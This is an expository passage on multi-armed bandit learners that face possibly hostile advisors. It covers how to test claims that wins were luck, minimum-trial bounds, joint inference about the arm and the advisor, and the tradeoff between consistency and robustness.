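The learner should store results and the advisor's comments separately, so that a comment never overwrites a recorded win. It can then keep two estimates of each arm's value, one from the raw results and one that accepts the advisor's account. The account affects the choice only when the two estimates favour different arms, and in that case the learner has a reason to test it.

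The learner can also ask the advisor to mark unreliable pulls before they happen, so the advisor can't single out the wins. If it marks half of the next 100 pulls, and the learner ignores those pulls however they turn out, about 50 results remain, of which about 30 are wins. The estimate is less precise but still centres on 60%. A learner that chooses between arms at random can ask for the mark before it draws the arm, which weakens the advisor further by making it commit before it knows which arm will be pulled.

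Discounting marked pulls works only if the learner discounts losses as well as wins. Otherwise an advisor can mark every pull in advance, and the learner will discount all the wins but count all the losses in full. The learner also has to decide before a pull how it will count each outcome, because an advisor can otherwise use one explanation for a win and another for a loss to lower the estimate either way.

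Discarding wins and losses alike gives little protection if the advisor chooses the period to discard after seeing the results. In the earlier record of three wins followed by three losses, a learner that discards the first three pulls, whatever they were, keeps only losses. Treating all arms alike has the same weakness. If a power failure disturbed both machines, the learner should discard the same period for both, but an advisor who has seen both records will pick the period whose removal makes the risky arm look worst.

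### Testing what the claim predicts

An honest advisor may discover a cause only after the cause has affected the results, so the learner can't reject every late explanation, but it can work out what each one predicts. For example, if outside help produced 30% of the results and has now stopped, the risky arm should win 3/7 of the time (about 43%) from now on.

Suppose the arm truly wins 60% of the time without help. Each new win is then $0.6/(3/7)=1.4$ times as probable as the claim implies, and each new loss $0.4/(4/7)=0.7$ times. Multiplying these factors gives the odds against the claim, so their logarithms add up. On average, each pull contributes

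$$0.6\ln1.4+0.4\ln0.7\approx0.0592.$$

The learner needs about $\ln20/0.0592\approx51$ pulls to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the claim is true, the learner loses an average of 1/14 of a win per pull compared with the safe arm, or about 3.6 wins over the whole test. If the learner leaves the arm because of a false claim, it loses 100 wins over 1,000 rounds.

Stronger claims are easier to test, and weaker ones are cheaper to test per pull:

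| Win rate the claim predicts | Pulls for average evidence of 20 to 1 | Wins given up if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 33% | 21 | 3.5 |
| 43% | 51 | 3.6 |
| 49% | 124 | 1.2 |

These figures are averages. After 51 pulls of a 60% arm, the evidence against the false claim falls short of 20 to 1 in almost half of all cases, and in about one case in eight the evidence favours the claim. The learner can instead keep pulling until the odds reach 20 to 1 for or against the claim. This takes about 50 pulls on average, and the learner wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most 5%.

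The test requires the learner to count the new wins in full. If the learner lets the advisor halve them too, a 60% arm will produce an adjusted win rate of about 43%, which will seem to confirm the advisor's claim. The learner should therefore get the advisor to agree, before the first new pull, that the luck is over. If the advisor later says that the luck came back and stopped again, that is a new claim, made after the first one failed.

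### A minimum trial

A learner can also decide, before it hears any comments, to pull the arm a fixed number of times and count every result. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives a safe number. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of $n$ pulls falls at least 0.1 below the true mean is at most

$$e^{-2n(0.1)^2}.$$

At $n=150$ the bound is $e^{-3}$, so an arm that wins 60% of the time has less than a 5% chance of showing a win rate of 50% or less. The inequality holds for any reward distribution on that range, but it is loose for simple wins and losses. For these, the exact probability after 150 pulls is under 1%, and about 75 pulls are enough to bring it below 5%.

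If the arm really wins 43% of the time, a trial of 150 pulls gives up about 11 wins, and one of 75 pulls about half as many. With an arm that never wins, the full 150 pulls would give up 75 wins. The learner can avoid most of that loss by ending the trial early if the raw results become very unlikely for a good arm. For example, an arm that wins 60% of the time loses ten pulls in a row only about once in 10,000 sets of ten.

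The trial protects a greedy learner from ordinary bad luck as well as from advisors. Without it, two thirds of greedy learners eventually leave the risky arm. With 150 compulsory pulls, only about 1% ever do, because a typical learner finishes the trial with 30 more wins than losses. If an advisor then persuades all these learners to erase three wins, the figure rises only to about 2%. The same comment does far more damage when it comes immediately after three opening wins.

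A minimum trial doesn't help a learner that later starts to count every win at half weight, because it still leaves in the end.

### Learning about the arm and the advisor together

The results of a test are also evidence about the advisor. Take the earlier example, in which half of all advisors are honest and the rest blame luck after every win. This time the luck is a passing fault. The learner thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a fault produced extra wins and that the arm will now win 43% of the time instead of 60%. An honest advisor would have said nothing without a fault, so the comment leaves three possibilities:

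| Advisor | Fault | Before the comment | After the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | 10% | 17% |
| Hostile | Yes | 10% | 17% |
| Hostile | No | 40% | 67% |

As in the earlier example, the claim is now 33% likely to be true and the advisor 17% likely to be honest. The learner then pulls the arm 51 more times. If the arm wins 60% of the time, typical results leave about a 2% chance that there was a fault and a 1% chance that the advisor is honest. If the arm wins 43% of the time, the chance of a fault rises to about 91%, and the chance that the advisor is honest rises to about 46%. The chance of honesty can't rise above its starting value of 50%, because a hostile advisor would have made the same true statement. In this model, an advisor earns more trust by keeping quiet after a win, since only honest advisors do so.

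A learner that judges the arm and the advisor separately can fall into circular reasoning. If it believes an advisor who says the arm is bad, it discounts the arm's wins, and the discounted record then seems to confirm the advice. Joint inference avoids this by using the raw results to judge both. The blocking rule for bad recommendations must also use the raw results.

The calculation assumes that hostile advisors always give advice. A hostile advisor might instead tell the truth for a while to gain trust, as the malicious expert does, and then lie about a good arm. The learner can allow for this by assuming that any advisor may change, but then its trust in honest advisors also fades over time.

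### The price of surviving bad advice

Research on algorithms with untrusted advice usually asks for two guarantees. Consistency means that the algorithm does almost as well as it could when the advice is right, and robustness means that it doesn't do much worse than it would without advice when the advice is wrong. Improving one guarantee often weakens the other. An advisor's claim that a run of wins was luck gives a simple example. Over 1,000 rounds, these are the expected losses for a learner that hears that the risky arm will win only 43% of the time from now on:

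| What the learner does | Wins lost if the claim is true | Wins lost if the arm wins 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | 0 | 100 |
| Pulls 51 times, stays only if the odds against the claim reach 20 to 1 | 4 | 46 |
| Pulls 51 times, stays if it wins more than half | 14 | 7 |
| Pulls 151 times, stays if it wins more than half | 13 | under 1 |
| Never leaves | 71 | 0 |

A learner gets the full benefit of a true claim only if it obeys immediately. It can set the required odds according to how much it trusts the advisor. With good reason for trust, it can demand strong evidence before it stays; otherwise, it can go by the majority of new results. Over 1,000 rounds, a longer trial does better than a short one on both counts because the extra pulls prevent mistakes that would last for the rest of the game.

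### Deafness to true claims

The main objection to all these rules is that a learner that ignores claims of luck will also ignore the true ones. In the last row of the table, a learner that never leaves loses 71 wins to a fault that an honest advisor warned it about. Real results are also often lucky. Suppose a learner has pulled each of 100 arms five times, and 99 of them win half the time and one wins 60% of the time. About three of the ordinary arms will have a perfect record. An arm with a perfect record is the good one only about 2% of the time, so an advisor who attributes the record to luck is nearly always correct.

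A learner that allows for chance in its beliefs doesn't need an advisor for the second case. If it knows good arms are rare, five straight wins raise its probability that an arm is the good one from 1% to only about 2%. The advisor's comment adds information only if it identifies a cause the learner couldn't have known about, such as the repair.

When an advisor claims that an arm will get worse, the learner can test the claim by continuing to pull the arm. This delays accepting the claim but does not rule it out. If the claim is true, the arm does worse from then on and the learner leaves it, usually after a small loss. If the claim is false and the learner leaves immediately, the error can last indefinitely. Testing therefore makes sense even for a learner that thinks the advisor is probably right, provided enough rounds remain.

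The reply is weaker when a single bad result can do great damage. In the attentive nurse example, 51 more pulls mean 51 more patients on the new treatment, and about four fewer recoveries if the nurse caused the early success. A doctor might accept that for the sake of later patients, but not if the treatment could kill. The calculations assume rewards between 0 and 1, so they don't cover a rare catastrophe. When one is possible, directly checking what caused the early success is much more useful than another trial.

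Testing also makes little sense near the end. With 50 rounds left, a learner that stays on the risky arm throughout gains 5 wins if the claim is false and loses about 3.6 if it is true. It should leave only if it thinks the claim is more than 58% likely to be true. In the example where half of all advisors blame a fault every time, the comment raises that probability to 33%, so the learner should stay.
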